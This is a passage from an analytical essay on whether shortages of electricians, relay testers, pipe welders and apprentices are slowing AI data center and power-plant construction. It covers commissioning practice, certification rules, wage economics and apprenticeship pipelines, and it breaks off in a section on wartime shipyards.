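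Developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, but SynMax now expects only about 200 to come online. A lack of electricians to finish the wiring can't be what is holding up a project that hasn't started, though a developer who can't find a contractor might delay the start.

Some projects that did start are late too. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites SynMax data, first reported by the *Financial Times*, suggesting that 40 percent of sites may miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies deny it. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved some of the data centers it is building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle disputed the report and said its sites were on track. Even if Bloomberg was right, we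 can't tell from "labor and materials" whether more electricians would have helped.

Data centers can miss their deadlines even as construction gets faster. In a separate analysis of 138 projects, SynMax found that data centers now take about five months less to build once work has begun. Developers may be promising dates that would have seemed unrealistic a few years ago and then missing them by a few months. SynMax sells schedule forecasts to the industry, so it has a reason to make the official dates look unreliable, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how fast construction has become.

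Epoch AI's records are the best evidence that labor has not stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. xAI equipped its first Colossus data center, in a former factory in Memphis, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* treats that as exceptional and gives one to three years as the usual time for a very large site. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt during the year. The fastest, Colossus 2, had a target of 12 months.

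These records would miss some kinds of labor shortage. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images or permits, but satellite images don't show electricians working indoors. Unless documents show otherwise, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and it uses a later date only if cooling or power equipment is still missing outside. If a short-handed crew took two extra months to connect cables, the records could still show the building opening on time.

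Epoch AI also tracks the richest customers in the market. If Microsoft or xAI needs another 500 electricians, it can pay enough to hire them away from other work, and the delay falls on a hospital or housing project that isn't tracked by satellite. There can be a serious shortage elsewhere even if the richest companies build quickly. But their speed is evidence against the claim that a lack of electricians is holding back AI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the program's sites, lists financing, equipment and political opposition as the remaining obstacles.

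### Is a shortage just a wage that is too low?

Many economists distrust the word "shortage." They argue that an employer that complains of one can't find enough workers *at the wage it is offering*. If it offered more, some electricians would work longer hours, some would return from retirement or other jobs, and more young people would enter the trade. On this view, slow wage growth is strong evidence that any shortage is small.

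The usual answer is that higher pay works slowly. Economists measure the response with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1 percent. If employers need a fixed number of extra workers, then roughly

$$\text{pay rise needed} = \frac{\text{extra workers needed}}{\text{elasticity of supply}},$$

with both the pay rise and the extra workers in percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country needs 10 percent more electricians. Over ten years, with time to train people, the elasticity might be 2, and a 5 percent raise would be enough. Within a single year it might be only 0.25, because almost everyone who could respond is already trained. Pay would then have to rise by 40 percent. Most of that money would go to electricians who were already working, and the country would get few extra hours for it.

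Pay is also slow to rise. Union contracts often fix wage rates for several years. A contractor that raises pay for new hires usually has to raise it for its existing crew too, so it may prefer to leave a few positions empty for a while. An 18-year-old who starts an apprenticeship because of high wages in 2026 won't finish until 2030 or 2031, and the boom will be over by then if CSIS's dot-com scenario is right.

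The economists are mostly right about a boom that lasts a decade, because better pay would bring in enough people. But if demand jumps suddenly, the other side has the stronger case, because higher pay mainly determines which projects get the existing workers.

AI companies would easily outbid homebuilders and utilities for electricians. At $100,000 a year, the 2,000 person-years of electrical work in a one-gigawatt data center cost about $200 million. Doubling that pay would add another $200 million to a project that costs tens of billions. CSIS similarly argues that labor is cheap compared with the hardware, while a data center left idle for lack of electricians ties up hundreds of millions of dollars. Homebuilders can't match such offers without pricing out their buyers, and a regulated utility generally needs its regulator's approval before it can charge customers for higher labor costs.

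However, outbidding a utility for workers can backfire. A data center developer that hires away the crew that was going to build the utility's new substation may finish its own wiring early and then wait for the utility to connect the data center.

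## Could a few small groups of certified specialists hold up whole projects?

Even a utility that wins back all its electricians may be unable to connect a data center if it lacks specialists to test the protection relays before the power goes on. Relay testers are a much smaller group than electricians, as are the welders who join high-pressure pipe. A shortage of either could hold up a project, but examples of projects that have waited for them are hard to find.

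### Testing a substation

A commissioning crew does as much of its work as it can with the system voltage off, when mistakes are least dangerous. In the workflow EE Power describes, the crew first checks that the installation matches the drawings, the bolts are tight and the metalwork is properly grounded. It also checks the station batteries, which keep relays and breakers working when the grid fails.

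Technicians then run electrical tests on the transformer. To test the insulation, a technician applies a high voltage between the windings and the grounded tank and measures the tiny current that leaks through. Moisture or damage makes the leak larger. To test the ratio, the technician applies a low voltage to one side and measures the voltage on the other. A transformer that steps 115,000 volts down to 11,500 should turn 115 volts into 11.5. The Irish grid operator's test forms, EirGrid's *Station Pre-Commissioning Test Schedules* (2025), have a space for the commissioner's name and a box for every fault or snag.

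Relays can't handle the thousands of amperes that flow through a substation, so current transformers supply them with a proportionally smaller current, for example 5 amperes for every 2,000. If someone mistakenly enters the ratio as 1,200 to 5 in the relay's settings, the relay will read 2,000 amperes as 1,200, so it may trip late or not at all.

Wiring a current transformer backwards can be worse. Large power transformers usually have differential protection, which compares the current going in with the current coming out:

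$$I_{\text{diff}} = |I_1 + I_2|$$

The relay counts current into the transformer as positive and current out of it as negative, after scaling for the voltage ratio. In a healthy transformer, 5 amperes in and 5 out add up to zero. If one current transformer is reversed, they add up to 10, which the relay treats as a severe internal fault, and it disconnects a healthy transformer. *Substation Commissioning*, a set of slides on these checks, recommends passing load current through the main conductors and comparing the readings with predicted values, which tests the ratio, the polarity and the continuity of the circuit all at once.

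A protection engineer chooses the relay settings by calculating how much current each kind of fault would produce and how long each relay should wait, so that the breaker nearest the fault opens first. On site, a technician tests the relay by secondary injection, which means disconnecting it from its current transformers, feeding it small currents that imitate a fault, and checking that the right breaker opens in time. Primary injection instead sends current through the main conductors, which tests the current transformers, wiring and relay together. Scharlach and Baltazar, engineers at the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, recommend primary injection because crews often test each part without checking how the parts interact.

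A three-phase line has seven basic faults for testers to simulate. Any of the three wires can touch the ground, any two can touch each other, or all three can fail at once. One company in FERC and NERC's *Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021) simulated only two of the seven, which could leave errors on the other wires undiscovered.

Relays at opposite ends of a transmission line often exchange signals to locate faults. In an end-to-end test, crews at both ends use satellite clocks to inject the same simulated fault at the same instant. The test needs specialists at two sites on the same day, and if different utilities own the two ends, they have to agree on the date. One company in the review skipped this test on some lines where it owned both ends.

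Finally, the crew energizes the substation's bus, then the transformer with nothing connected to its output, then the outgoing lines. A transformer can briefly draw several times its normal current when switched on, and the relay must not trip on that surge. Afterward, the crew samples the transformer's oil as a baseline, because a later rise in dissolved gas would suggest overheating or sparking inside.

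### What relay records show about the quality of this work

A protection system misoperates when it fails to act, acts too slowly or acts when it shouldn't. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations in 2024, against 19,370 protection system operations, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020.

Incorrect settings caused 26 percent of the 2024 misoperations, and errors in logic or design caused another 8 percent. People mostly make these mistakes at a desk. Mistakes that crews left behind on site caused another 9 percent. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) lists typical examples, such as an open test switch, a wiring error, or settings loaded into the wrong relay. Desk errors were nearly four times as common as errors left on site, although good commissioning should catch many of both.

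ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in parts of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, describes a 2024 case in which an error left on site kept a relay from disconnecting a generator during a fault on the 345,000-volt system. The fault could have damaged the generator. Across North America, 34 of the 60 transmission disturbances that NERC analyzed in 2024 involved a misoperation.

Errors haven't become more common in most places, as they probably would if utilities were running out of competent protection staff. Misoperations in ReliabilityFirst's region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. The western grid had a misoperation rate of 4.3 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. Misoperations did rise in the northeastern region, from 128 in 2022 to 191 in 2024, partly because of flooding and repeated failures of the same equipment.

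This is only weak evidence against a shortage. Many of these relays have been in service for years, so the record provides little information about new construction. A utility without enough testers might also delay a project instead of skipping tests, and then the shortage would affect its schedules but not its relay record.

### Testing a data center

Data center builders commonly divide commissioning into five levels, although firms draw the boundaries differently. At level 1, the owner's representatives watch the manufacturer test the equipment in the factory. Level 2 covers inspection on delivery and after installation. At level 3, technicians start each machine separately. At level 4, they test each system as a whole, such as a group of generators with its controls.

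Level 5 tests everything together. The team connects load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power as the servers will, and then cuts the grid supply at full load. The batteries have to power the building until the generators start, and the cooling has to recover before the rooms overheat. The team repeats the test with a generator or pump deliberately out of service, and then checks the return to grid power. If a transfer switch reacts too slowly, adjusting it may take an hour, but the team may have to repeat a day of tests.

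A data center can pass all these tests and still cause problems for the grid, because its backup systems protect the servers by disconnecting them from a disturbed supply. Twice in 2025, data centers initiated cuts in their demand of more than 1,000 megawatts, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Losing that much demand at once can disturb the grid much as losing a large power plant does. NERC (2026) planned to publish an alert in early May with "essential actions" for such loads, including some on commissioning and protection. More checks at the connection to the grid would mean more work for protection engineers and relay technicians.

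### Who may test, and who may sign

The testers, the quality-control staff and the owner typically sign the final test report. Utilities otherwise largely set their own rules. Two of the eight companies in FERC and NERC's review required a licensed professional engineer to lead commissioning. Some required classes and formal qualification, while a few relied on years of experience and had no objective test of competence. Four allowed the crew that installed the equipment to test it too, which requires fewer people but makes mistakes easier to miss.

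A professional engineer's license usually takes a four-year degree, about four years of experience, and exams. Many contracts require technicians to have NETA certification, which has four levels.

| NETA level | Experience required | Training hours in total | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trainee | None | Not specified | Simple measurements under direct supervision |
| 2, assistant | 2 years | 200 | Limited testing, usually under direct supervision |
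| 3, technician | 5 years | 464 | Moderately complex tests, power switching, supervising levels 1 and 2 |
| 4, senior technician | 10 years | 704 | Large projects, several crews, complex investigations |

The training for Level 3 would fit into twelve weeks of full-time study, but Level 3 also requires years of experience. Most people who reach it at the end of 2026 will have entered the field around 2021, before the current data center boom. A testing firm can hire trainees quickly, but it needs someone at Level 3 or 4 to supervise them.

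Other rules restrict the supply further. NETA requires accredited testing firms to have no competing service or manufacturing interests, so the contractor that wires a data center can't get its own test department accredited. Technicians hold the certification as employees of an accredited company, so a developer that hires one away gets a skilled worker who is no longer NETA-certified. Technicians must also recertify every three years by earning credits, retaking the exam or moving up a level, according to NETA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The standard behind the scheme, which NETA (2026) has just revised, also allows an alternate certification path for individuals, which an owner in a hurry could accept instead.

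### A small group that everyone needs at the end

Many of the country's 20,900 powerhouse, substation and relay repairers maintain existing equipment instead of testing new installations. Shermco's *About Us* describes the company as North America's largest NETA-accredited testing organization, with more than 700 NETA technicians and 230 engineers at 41 service centers in the United States and Canada. If the largest firm has 700, the two countries probably have thousands of certified technicians.

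A small group of certified technicians may be enough on average, because each project needs few testers. The plan for the small Mount Shasta substation called for two people over two months. At that rate, 700 technicians working in pairs could test about 2,100 such substations a year if they did nothing else. Large substations and data centers take far more work, and existing equipment needs testing too.

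Having several projects ready for testing at once is a bigger risk than the average workload. Suppose one crew tests all the substations in a region that builds six a year, and each takes two months to test. The crew has exactly enough time, and no substation has to wait if one becomes ready every two months. But if a late shipment of transformers leaves all six ready on the same day, the last one waits ten months for its test to begin, even though the number of testers and the amount of work are the same.

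The region could bring in another crew from elsewhere. Seven of the eight companies that FERC and NERC reviewed used contractors for commissioning. Outside crews can cover a local peak, but they help much less if every region is busy, because the contractors' technicians come from the same national pool.

### Does the world need 1.5 million more power engineers?

Protection engineers are even harder to count than technicians, because US employment statistics don't separate them from other electrical engineers. The best-known forecast covers all power engineers. IEEE Power & Energy Society and Kearney's *The future of the energy workforce* (2025) estimates that the world will need between 450,000 and 1.5 million more of them by 2030.

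| Investment scenario | Extra engineers by 2030 | Growth in engineers from 2023 | Growth in annual investment from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 450,000 | 61% | 22% |
| All announced climate pledges met | 900,000 | 117% | 67% |
| Path to net zero by 2050 | 1.5 million | 208% | 142% |

The last column follows from the study's own investment figures. Under current policies, the number of engineers would have to grow almost three times as fast as spending, so each dollar spent would require about a third more engineers than it does now. That is a large increase for seven years, even though digital controls and variable power sources make engineering more complex. The forecast also depends heavily on climate policy. The 1.5 million figure assumes that governments and companies invest enough to reach net zero, and 2030 is only four years away.

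*Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) cites the upper figure without that condition, as a projected shortage of up to 1.5 million engineers in distribution engineering alone. The original figure covers all power engineers and is the number of additional engineers that the most ambitious scenario would require. The shortage would be that number minus the engineers who will enter the field by 2030.

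Their software lets an engineer ask in ordinary language for a study of a local distribution grid and get it in under two minutes instead of hours, with the same results as conventional scripting. It doesn't set protection relays, but protection engineers also spend much of their time on calculations, and incorrect settings are the largest category of human error in NERC's data. AI could plausibly reduce the engineers' workload before it reduces that of the technicians, who have to connect test equipment at the site.

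People have long warned of a shortage. Electricity Forum's *Engineer shortage puts smart grid at risk*, from the early Obama years, quotes the president of the IEEE Power & Energy Society saying that universities were graduating too few power engineers. IEEE (2018) warned that half of the US energy workforce might retire within five to ten years. Eight years later, the industry has more lineworkers and its relays misoperate less often. Either the retirements came more slowly than IEEE feared, or utilities replaced the people who left. In the newer survey by IEEE Power & Energy Society and Kearney, only about 15 percent of power engineers worldwide planned to retire in the next decade.

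### Have projects waited for testers?

Most of the evidence for a bottleneck comes from forecasts and employers' opinions. In the IEEE Power & Energy Society and Kearney survey, up to 40 percent of executives named a lack of sufficiently skilled people, and competition for them, as one of their greatest challenges in filling engineering jobs. This is good evidence that hiring is difficult, but not that a finished substation stood idle because nobody could test it.

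To show that, a utility would have to publish the dates when the installation was ready for testing and when the test crew arrived. It would also have to show that the outage, the equipment at the far end of the line and the power supply were ready in the meantime. Otherwise, the crew may have arrived late because testing could not have started earlier. Project owners rarely publish such detail, so these delays could be fairly common without anyone outside the industry knowing.

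The case for a *future* bottleneck is stronger. Testing is the last step in a project, beginners can't do it alone, and a sudden rise in construction would require testers who had started five years earlier. Utilities could loosen their own rules on who may test, which would quickly add testers but probably also cause more misoperations.

### How a pipe welder qualifies

Welders of high-pressure pipe also need formal qualification, but theirs depends on a test of skill and has no minimum period of experience.

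Welding at power plants in the United States generally follows Section IX of the boiler and pressure vessel code published by ASME, the mechanical engineers' society. The contractor first writes a welding procedure, which specifies details such as the metal, filler and heat. To prove the procedure works, the contractor makes a sample weld, which a laboratory cuts up, pulls apart and bends. Each welder must then make a test weld to show they can follow a procedure. An examiner bends strips cut from that weld and looks for cracks, or checks the whole weld with X-rays or ultrasound.

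A test result qualifies a welder for only certain kinds of work. A welder who passes with stick electrodes still needs another test for gas tungsten arc welding, the slower and more precise process that crews often use for the first pass inside a pipe joint. The qualification also depends on the type of filler metal, the pipe diameter, the weld thickness and the welding position. A pipe is easiest to weld when it rotates and the welder stays in one place. In the hardest standard test, called 6G, the pipe is fixed at a 45-degree angle and the welder has to work all the way around it. Passing that test qualifies the welder for every other position.

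A welder's qualification for a process lapses if the welder doesn't use that process for six months. It also doesn't automatically transfer to a new employer, because each contractor is responsible for its own welders. Some contractors save time by testing welders jointly, so one test weld counts for several firms.

Welding on cross-country pipelines usually follows a different standard, the American Petroleum Institute's API 1104. For its broadest qualification, a welder joins two pipes end to end and then cuts, fits and welds a branch onto a pipe. Pipeline welders often work from the top of the pipe downward, which is fast, while power plant welders usually work upward. Either standard requires a new test when a welder changes direction, so a pipeline welder can't start at a power plant right away. However, an experienced one may need only some practice and a day of testing.

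Nuclear plants use the Section IX tests and add many other requirements. The builder must keep records tracing each important weld to the welder, the procedure and the batch of filler metal. An independent inspector can require work to stop at set points until an inspection is complete. Where a welder has less than about a foot of clearance around a joint, Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance calls for a practice test in an equally cramped space. These requirements reduce the number of welds a crew finishes in a week, even when every weld is good.

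### What a rejected weld costs

An inspector looks at each weld first. Dye or magnetic particles can reveal cracks at the surface. For the hottest and highest-pressure lines, codes also require X-rays, gamma rays or ultrasound to find flaws inside. Everyone else has to leave the area during X-ray or gamma-ray testing, so crews often do it at night, while other work can continue near ultrasound testing.

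If the inspector rejects a weld, someone grinds out the flaw, welds the joint again and has it inspected again. Some high-temperature steels also need careful heating before welding and hours of heat treatment afterward, and the crew has to repeat both. Let $h$ be the hours needed for a weld, $r$ the share that inspectors reject and $R$ the hours needed for a repair. If every repair succeeds, the average is

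$$\text{hours per accepted weld} = h + rR.$$

The combined-cycle plant at Luna has 80,000 feet of pipe, which would mean about 4,000 joints if every length were 20 feet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weld takes 6 hours and a repair takes 12. Raising the rejection rate from 2 percent to 10 percent would then raise the average time per weld from 6.24 hours to 7.2. Over 4,000 welds, that adds 3,840 hours, or a little under two person-years.

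Two person-years is little labor for a whole power plant, but the delay can be out of proportion to the hours of work. The builder can't pressure-test a steam line until every joint in it is sound, so one late rejection can hold up the line and everything that needs steam from it. A rejection can also lead to more inspections. Under the ASME code for process plants, which covers much of the piping at gas export terminals, a bad weld found in a spot check means inspecting two more by the same welder, and still more if either fails.

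### Are there enough pipe welders?

Apprentice pipefitters take four or five years to become journeymen, and many learn to weld along the way. Someone who only wants to weld can train in much less time. The country has about 510,600 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, and more than 400,000 workers in a separate federal category for welders. Neither number measures how many people can weld high-pressure pipe, because the first includes people who repair bathrooms and the second consists mostly of factory workers, many of whom have never welded a fixed pipe.

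The electricity boom alone would require few pipefitters relative to the size of the workforce. At the Alamitos plant's rate of 1.4 person-years of labor per megawatt, with pipefitters doing about 15 percent of the work, a gigawatt of gas power takes roughly 210 person-years of pipefitting. Even if gas plants supplied all 50 gigawatts of new generation in the highest CSIS scenario, building them would take about 10,500 person-years of pipefitting, or an average of about 2,600 pipefitters over four years. That is about half a percent of all plumbers and pipefitters, although it would be a much larger share of those who can weld high-pressure pipe.

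Gas plants compete with other projects for pipefitters. Export terminals on the Gulf Coast need long runs of pipe for gas at very low temperatures, new pipelines have to supply both the terminals and the power plants, and data centers need pipefitters for their cooling systems. A 1-gigawatt gas plant built over 30 months would employ about 85 pipefitters on average and perhaps 150 to 200 at its peak. A remote site near a large export terminal could have trouble finding that many. Welding machines can do some of the work where many joints are alike.

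Power Magazine reports that the International Energy Agency lists pipefitters, along with electricians and lineworkers, among the occupations in especially short supply. It also reports that these applied technical occupations have added 2.5 million positions worldwide since 2019, so employers evidently can find people, though not as many as they want. As with the relay testers, this evidence doesn't show that any project had its pipe, turbine and permits and was waiting only for welders.

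A project can also run late with much of its pipework unfinished for reasons other than a shortage of welders. The lead contractor at Golden Pass, an export terminal in Texas, filed for bankruptcy in 2024 after costs rose far beyond its budget. It laid off thousands of workers, the owners had to reorganize the job around the remaining contractors, and for a while pipe welders were waiting for the project to be ready for them.

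Pipe welders seem less likely than relay testers to hold up power construction for long. Solar farms barely need them, and a skilled welder can qualify for a new kind of joint within days, whereas NETA requires years of experience for a Level 3 technician. A shortage of welders is most likely at gas plants, especially if manufacturers clear their turbine backlog quickly and many plants need pipe crews at once.

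## Why does training take four or five years, and can it be shortened?

Classes take up little of an apprenticeship. *Written Statement of Natasha Sherwood* (2026) puts the recommended federal minimum at 144 hours of classes for every 2,000 hours on the job. Over a four-year program, that is 576 hours of classes, or about fourteen weeks of full-time study. The 8,000 hours on the job are paid, supervised work, and whether training can be shortened depends mostly on what those hours are for.

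### The hours and the calendar

Nonunion electricians usually need 8,000 hours of work over four years, and the standard union program takes 10,000 hours over five, according to Quartz. JATC Local 26's *Inside Wireman 'A' Apprenticeship Program*, which trains union electricians around Washington, D.C., also lasts five years but requires only 8,000 hours of work, plus 800 hours of classes. Lineworkers train for three or four years. Substation technicians in California and Nevada need 7,000 hours, according to IBEW Local 1245's *Substation Technician Apprenticeship Applications Open February 9 through February 20* (2026).

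In a boom, apprentices can accumulate work hours faster than the normal schedule requires. Hsu (2026), in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, describes a fourth-year Local 26 apprentice who works 60 hours a week at a data center. At that pace, for 48 weeks a year, an apprentice would reach 8,000 hours in less than three years. But the overtime doesn't let anyone finish early, because nearly every step up in Local 26's program requires another year of school as well as more hours.

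In 2023 the federal government approved a four-year version of the union's five-year apprenticeship, which keeps the same number of job hours but moves classes online. If the shorter version works as intended, the fifth year was mostly due to scheduling.

### What the work teaches, and what the law requires

On the job, apprentices learn to apply their classroom training to buildings that don't match the drawings. Local 26 moves each apprentice to a new contractor every year to vary their work, because someone who spent four years mounting identical cable trays would log the same hours but learn much less.

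Some of the training hours exist for the employer's benefit. Local 26 apprentices start at 45 percent of a journeyman's pay and work up to 80 percent. Contractors probably lose money on a beginner, who makes mistakes and takes up a journeyman's time. They can earn it back in the last year or two, when the apprentice does most of what a journeyman does for less pay. A shorter program would give them less time to recover the cost.

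State law can also set a minimum training time. Texas requires 8,000 supervised hours for a journeyman's license, but only 4,000 for a license limited to wiring homes. New York State leaves electrician licensing to cities and counties. Where the state sets a minimum, an apprentice who could pass the exam after two years still has to finish the required hours. These laws restrict only unsupervised work, so a beginner can pull cable next to a journeyman on the first day.

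Lineworkers generally need no state license, but their training takes almost as long as electricians' because utilities and unions want that much experience in people who work around high voltage. If states repealed their minimum hours for electricians, many employers would probably still insist on several years of training.

States also limit how many apprentices a contractor may use. Massachusetts allows one for each licensed electrician on a job, while Colorado allows three. Sherwood, who runs workforce programs for the Independent Electrical Contractors (IEC), an association of nonunion firms, argues that strict ratios keep small contractors from training people. Sherwood also objects to rules in states including Nevada, Oregon and Washington that may require a new program to prove that the area needs it or to pay the same wages as existing programs. The IEC's members compete with union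 contractors, who run many of the existing programs, so the IEC has an interest in loosening the rules and the union side has an interest in keeping them.

### How many people finish

In fiscal 2025, construction apprenticeship programs across all trades had 313,000 to 336,000 active apprentices and 38,000 to 43,000 completions, according to Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists*. Construction Executive's *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Program Enrollment Up 60%, Growing Faster Than Unions* (2026) gives a rival association's estimate of about 324,000 apprentices and 40,000 completions. Both use the same federal data and estimate figures for missing states, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

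Sherwood told Congress that these programs produce only 10 to 13 percent of the journeymen the industry needs each year. That figure is misleading because it divides the number of people who complete the programs by a forecast shortage of all construction workers, including laborers who never serve a long apprenticeship. Sherwood also said in the same testimony that the country needs 80,000 "net new" electricians a year, which wrongly treats job openings as growth.

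The IEC had 21,605 electrical apprentices in 2025 and says they were 15 percent of the national total, which implies

$$\frac{21{,}605}{0.15} \approx 144{,}000 \text{ electrical apprentices.}$$

A footnote in Sherwood's testimony gives the number of registered electrical apprentices as about 135,000 instead. Federal job counts include trainees, so with either figure, roughly one electrician in six is a registered apprentice. About one in eight construction apprentices finishes each year. If electrical apprentices finish at the same rate, they add about 17,000 or 18,000 journeymen a year.

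Quartz cites a study by the research firm Mathematica in which only about 45 percent of registered apprentices completed their programs. The construction figures look consistent with a low completion rate. An eighth of apprentices finish each year, but more than a fifth would if everyone completed a program averaging four and a half years. Part of the gap comes from growth, because enrollment has risen 31.5 percent since 2020 and the largest classes haven't reached the end yet. People who drop out can still work in the trade, at least where a license isn't required.

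Nonunion programs probably lose more people than union programs do. According to Sherwood, they have about half of all electrical apprentices but two-thirds of the new ones. If intake were steady, that would mean their apprentices stay only half as long on average as union apprentices. Nonunion programs last four years instead of five, which explains a small part of the difference. The rest must come from faster recent growth or more people quitting, and the published totals don't separate the two.

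### Plenty of applicants, too few places

Local 26 is sometimes said to have accepted 880 of 5,000 applicants, but the figure is unconfirmed. Neither Hsu nor Fore (2026), in *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat*, gives it, although both report on the local. An intake of 880 is plausible, since Fore reports that the local's membership has doubled since 2018 to more than 14,700. That is a gain of roughly 900 people a year, though some were surely experienced electricians who joined from elsewhere.

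If it is right, Local 26 is unusually easy to get into. On Long Island, 884 people applied to Local 25's program, nearly 500 passed the aptitude test, and 45 to 50 will get in, according to LaborPress' *IBEW Local 25’s apprenticeship drives interest in electrical trades on Long Island*. In Ann Arbor, up to 1,200 people a year apply for 30 to 60 places, according to WNY Labor Today's *In Michigan, Electrical Apprenticeship ‘Demand Grows As Industry Expands’* (2026). Applications to commercial electrical programs nationwide rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024. One person can apply to several programs, but far more people clearly want to start than there are places.

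CSIS argues that instructors are perhaps the scarcest resource for training. Teaching often pays $50,000 to $70,000, well below what experienced electricians can earn at data centers. A training center with suitable high-voltage or cooling equipment can cost $5 million to $10 million.

These are obstacles for a local program with a small budget, but they would be cheap to remove. Local 26 apprentices attend about 23 days of class a year. If an instructor teaches 20 apprentices at a time, 230 days a year, that instructor can handle 200 a year, and all 144,000 apprentices would need about 720 instructors. Doubling the number of apprentices would take another 720, less than 0.1% of the country's electricians. Paying all 1,440 instructors an extra $50,000 a year would cost $72 million, which the AI companies could easily cover.

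Job places are harder to create because each apprentice needs a contractor with enough work and a journeyman to supervise. WSLC (2026), the newsletter of Washington State's labor council, calls the skilled labor shortage a "false narrative." It describes apprentices who can't get enough hours to finish and workers who spend months on out-of-work lists, and argues that programs there can't responsibly admit more people. A labor council naturally wants more work for its members, but apprentices can be idle in Washington while Abilene is desperately short of workers.

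Unions also have reason to be cautious about adding apprentices. In the 2008 recession, nearly one in four of the IBEW's construction members were out of work. When the IBEW discussed how a local might find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for perhaps five or ten years of data center work, its president warned members to keep their history in mind. An oversized class of apprentices would graduate as that work was running out and compete with existing members for the remaining jobs.

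Programs can grow quickly once the people running them expect the work to last. The IBEW's program for construction electricians grew from about 36,000 apprentices in 2020 to more than 52,000, according to The Electrical Worker (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that a Boilermakers local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years is now putting together a class of more than 200.

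Nonunion contractors have a different reason to train too few people. The Texas Tribune interviewed the owner of a small Abilene electrical firm who pays $20 an hour and lost five workers to data centers paying $35. Some had trained and worked at the firm for years. A contractor who expects to lose workers this way would rather hire trained workers than train them. That may help explain why nearly 68 percent of construction apprentices are in union programs, though only 11 percent of the construction workforce is unionized. Union contractors share the cost of training, and a worker who leaves one often goes to another. The IEC instead blames paperwork and state obstruction, and both explanations could be true.

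### What happens when a region doubles its intake

Suppose a region has 10,000 journeymen, and 1,000 apprentices start a four-year program each year. All the numbers in this example are invented except the 45 percent completion rate. Of each class, 700 reach the second year, 550 reach the third, and 450 reach the fourth and finish. They replace 450 journeymen who retire or leave.

Apprentices do useful work, but they also take up journeymen's time. Suppose that, after subtracting that time, a first-year apprentice adds 20 percent as much output as a journeyman, a second-year apprentice 40 percent, a third-year apprentice 60 percent and a fourth-year apprentice 80 percent. The region starts with the equivalent of 11,170 journeymen, then doubles its apprentice intake to 2,000.

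| Year after the change | Extra apprentices | Extra journeymen | Extra output, in journeymen | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 2% |
| 2 | 1,700 | 0 | 480 | 4% |
| 3 | 2,250 | 0 | 810 | 7% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0 | 1,170 | 10% |
| 5 | 2,700 | 450 | 1,620 | 15% |
| 6 | 2,700 | 900 | 2,070 | 19% |

The region gets no extra journeymen for four years, or five with a five-year program, but the extra apprentices add output from the start. By year 4, they have raised it by a tenth. Output could even fall in the first year if beginners slow their supervisors down more than assumed. New workers also get hurt more often.

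The region could get some journeymen sooner by helping its existing apprentices finish. In this example, 100 people quit after their third year. If they all stayed, the region would have 100 more journeymen one year later without admitting more apprentices.

Legal limits on the ratio of apprentices to journeymen wouldn't stop this region, which would have 5,400 apprentices for at least 10,000 journeymen. The ratio is even lower nationally, where about 677,000 electricians aren't registered apprentices, almost five for each one who is, although some of them are self-employed or still learning. But the limits apply to each contractor or job, so a Massachusetts firm with two licensed electricians on a job can't add a third apprentice there, even if a bigger firm across town has room for fifty.

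### Ways to get useful workers sooner

The quickest approach is to teach people one part of the job. Meta announced its America's Workforce Academy in June, according to Deseret News' *A good job you probably don't want* (2026). Meta has committed $115 million to the program, which offers four weeks of paid training and a guaranteed place on one of its construction sites. Four weeks is enough to learn how to mount cable trays or pull and label cable. If those tasks take up a third of a journeyman's day, enough helpers could free that time for terminations and testing. But the helpers still need supervision, and in some states they count toward the ratio.

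Simulators let apprentices practice tasks that rarely come up on an ordinary job, such as isolating a live switchboard or looking for a fault that a real site might not produce for years. Google has developed virtual-reality lessons with the contractors' association NECA and the Electrical Training Alliance, which writes the union curriculum. But simulators can't shorten training much if they replace only classroom time, which makes up about 7 percent of the hours. They could save a year only if licensing boards counted simulator practice as work experience.

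Google's money is spread more thinly. Last year it pledged $15 million to expand the supply of electrical workers. Quartz also reports that Google is putting $50 million into a fund meant to train more than 300,000 workers in over 20 states. That is less than $170 per person, which would pay for a short course but only a small part of an apprenticeship.

Federal rules allow programs to shorten training by giving credit for earlier experience, but many arrangements for veterans only make it easier to get in. One union program, advertised on SHRM's hiring site for veterans, offers an interview to anyone with two years in a relevant military job or 4,000 documented hours in the trade, half of what a four-year apprenticeship requires. The interview doesn't shorten the training, whereas credit for those 4,000 hours would cut it by two years. Recognizing foreign licenses could avoid most of the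 delay for electricians who earned them abroad.

Competency-based programs go further and promote apprentices when they can show a skill, whatever their hours. Federal rules also permit these programs, but a fast learner must still wait in a state that requires 8,000 hours for a license. The change would therefore matter most for lineworkers and substation technicians, whose required hours are set by employers and unions. These programs also need good tests. An examiner can watch someone bend conduit, but testing whether that person will notice an unexpected live circuit at the end of a twelve-hour shift is much harder. Long experience is a crude substitute for such a test. Real-time AI instruction might eventually change how much a beginner has to remember, which is separate from how fast a person learns.

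### The wartime shipyards

The United States has tried very fast training before. Its shipyards had fewer than 200,000 workers in mid-1940 and more than 1.5 million in 1943, most of whom had never built a ship. The yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel. The first took around eight months, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks, and the labor hours per ship had roughly halved.

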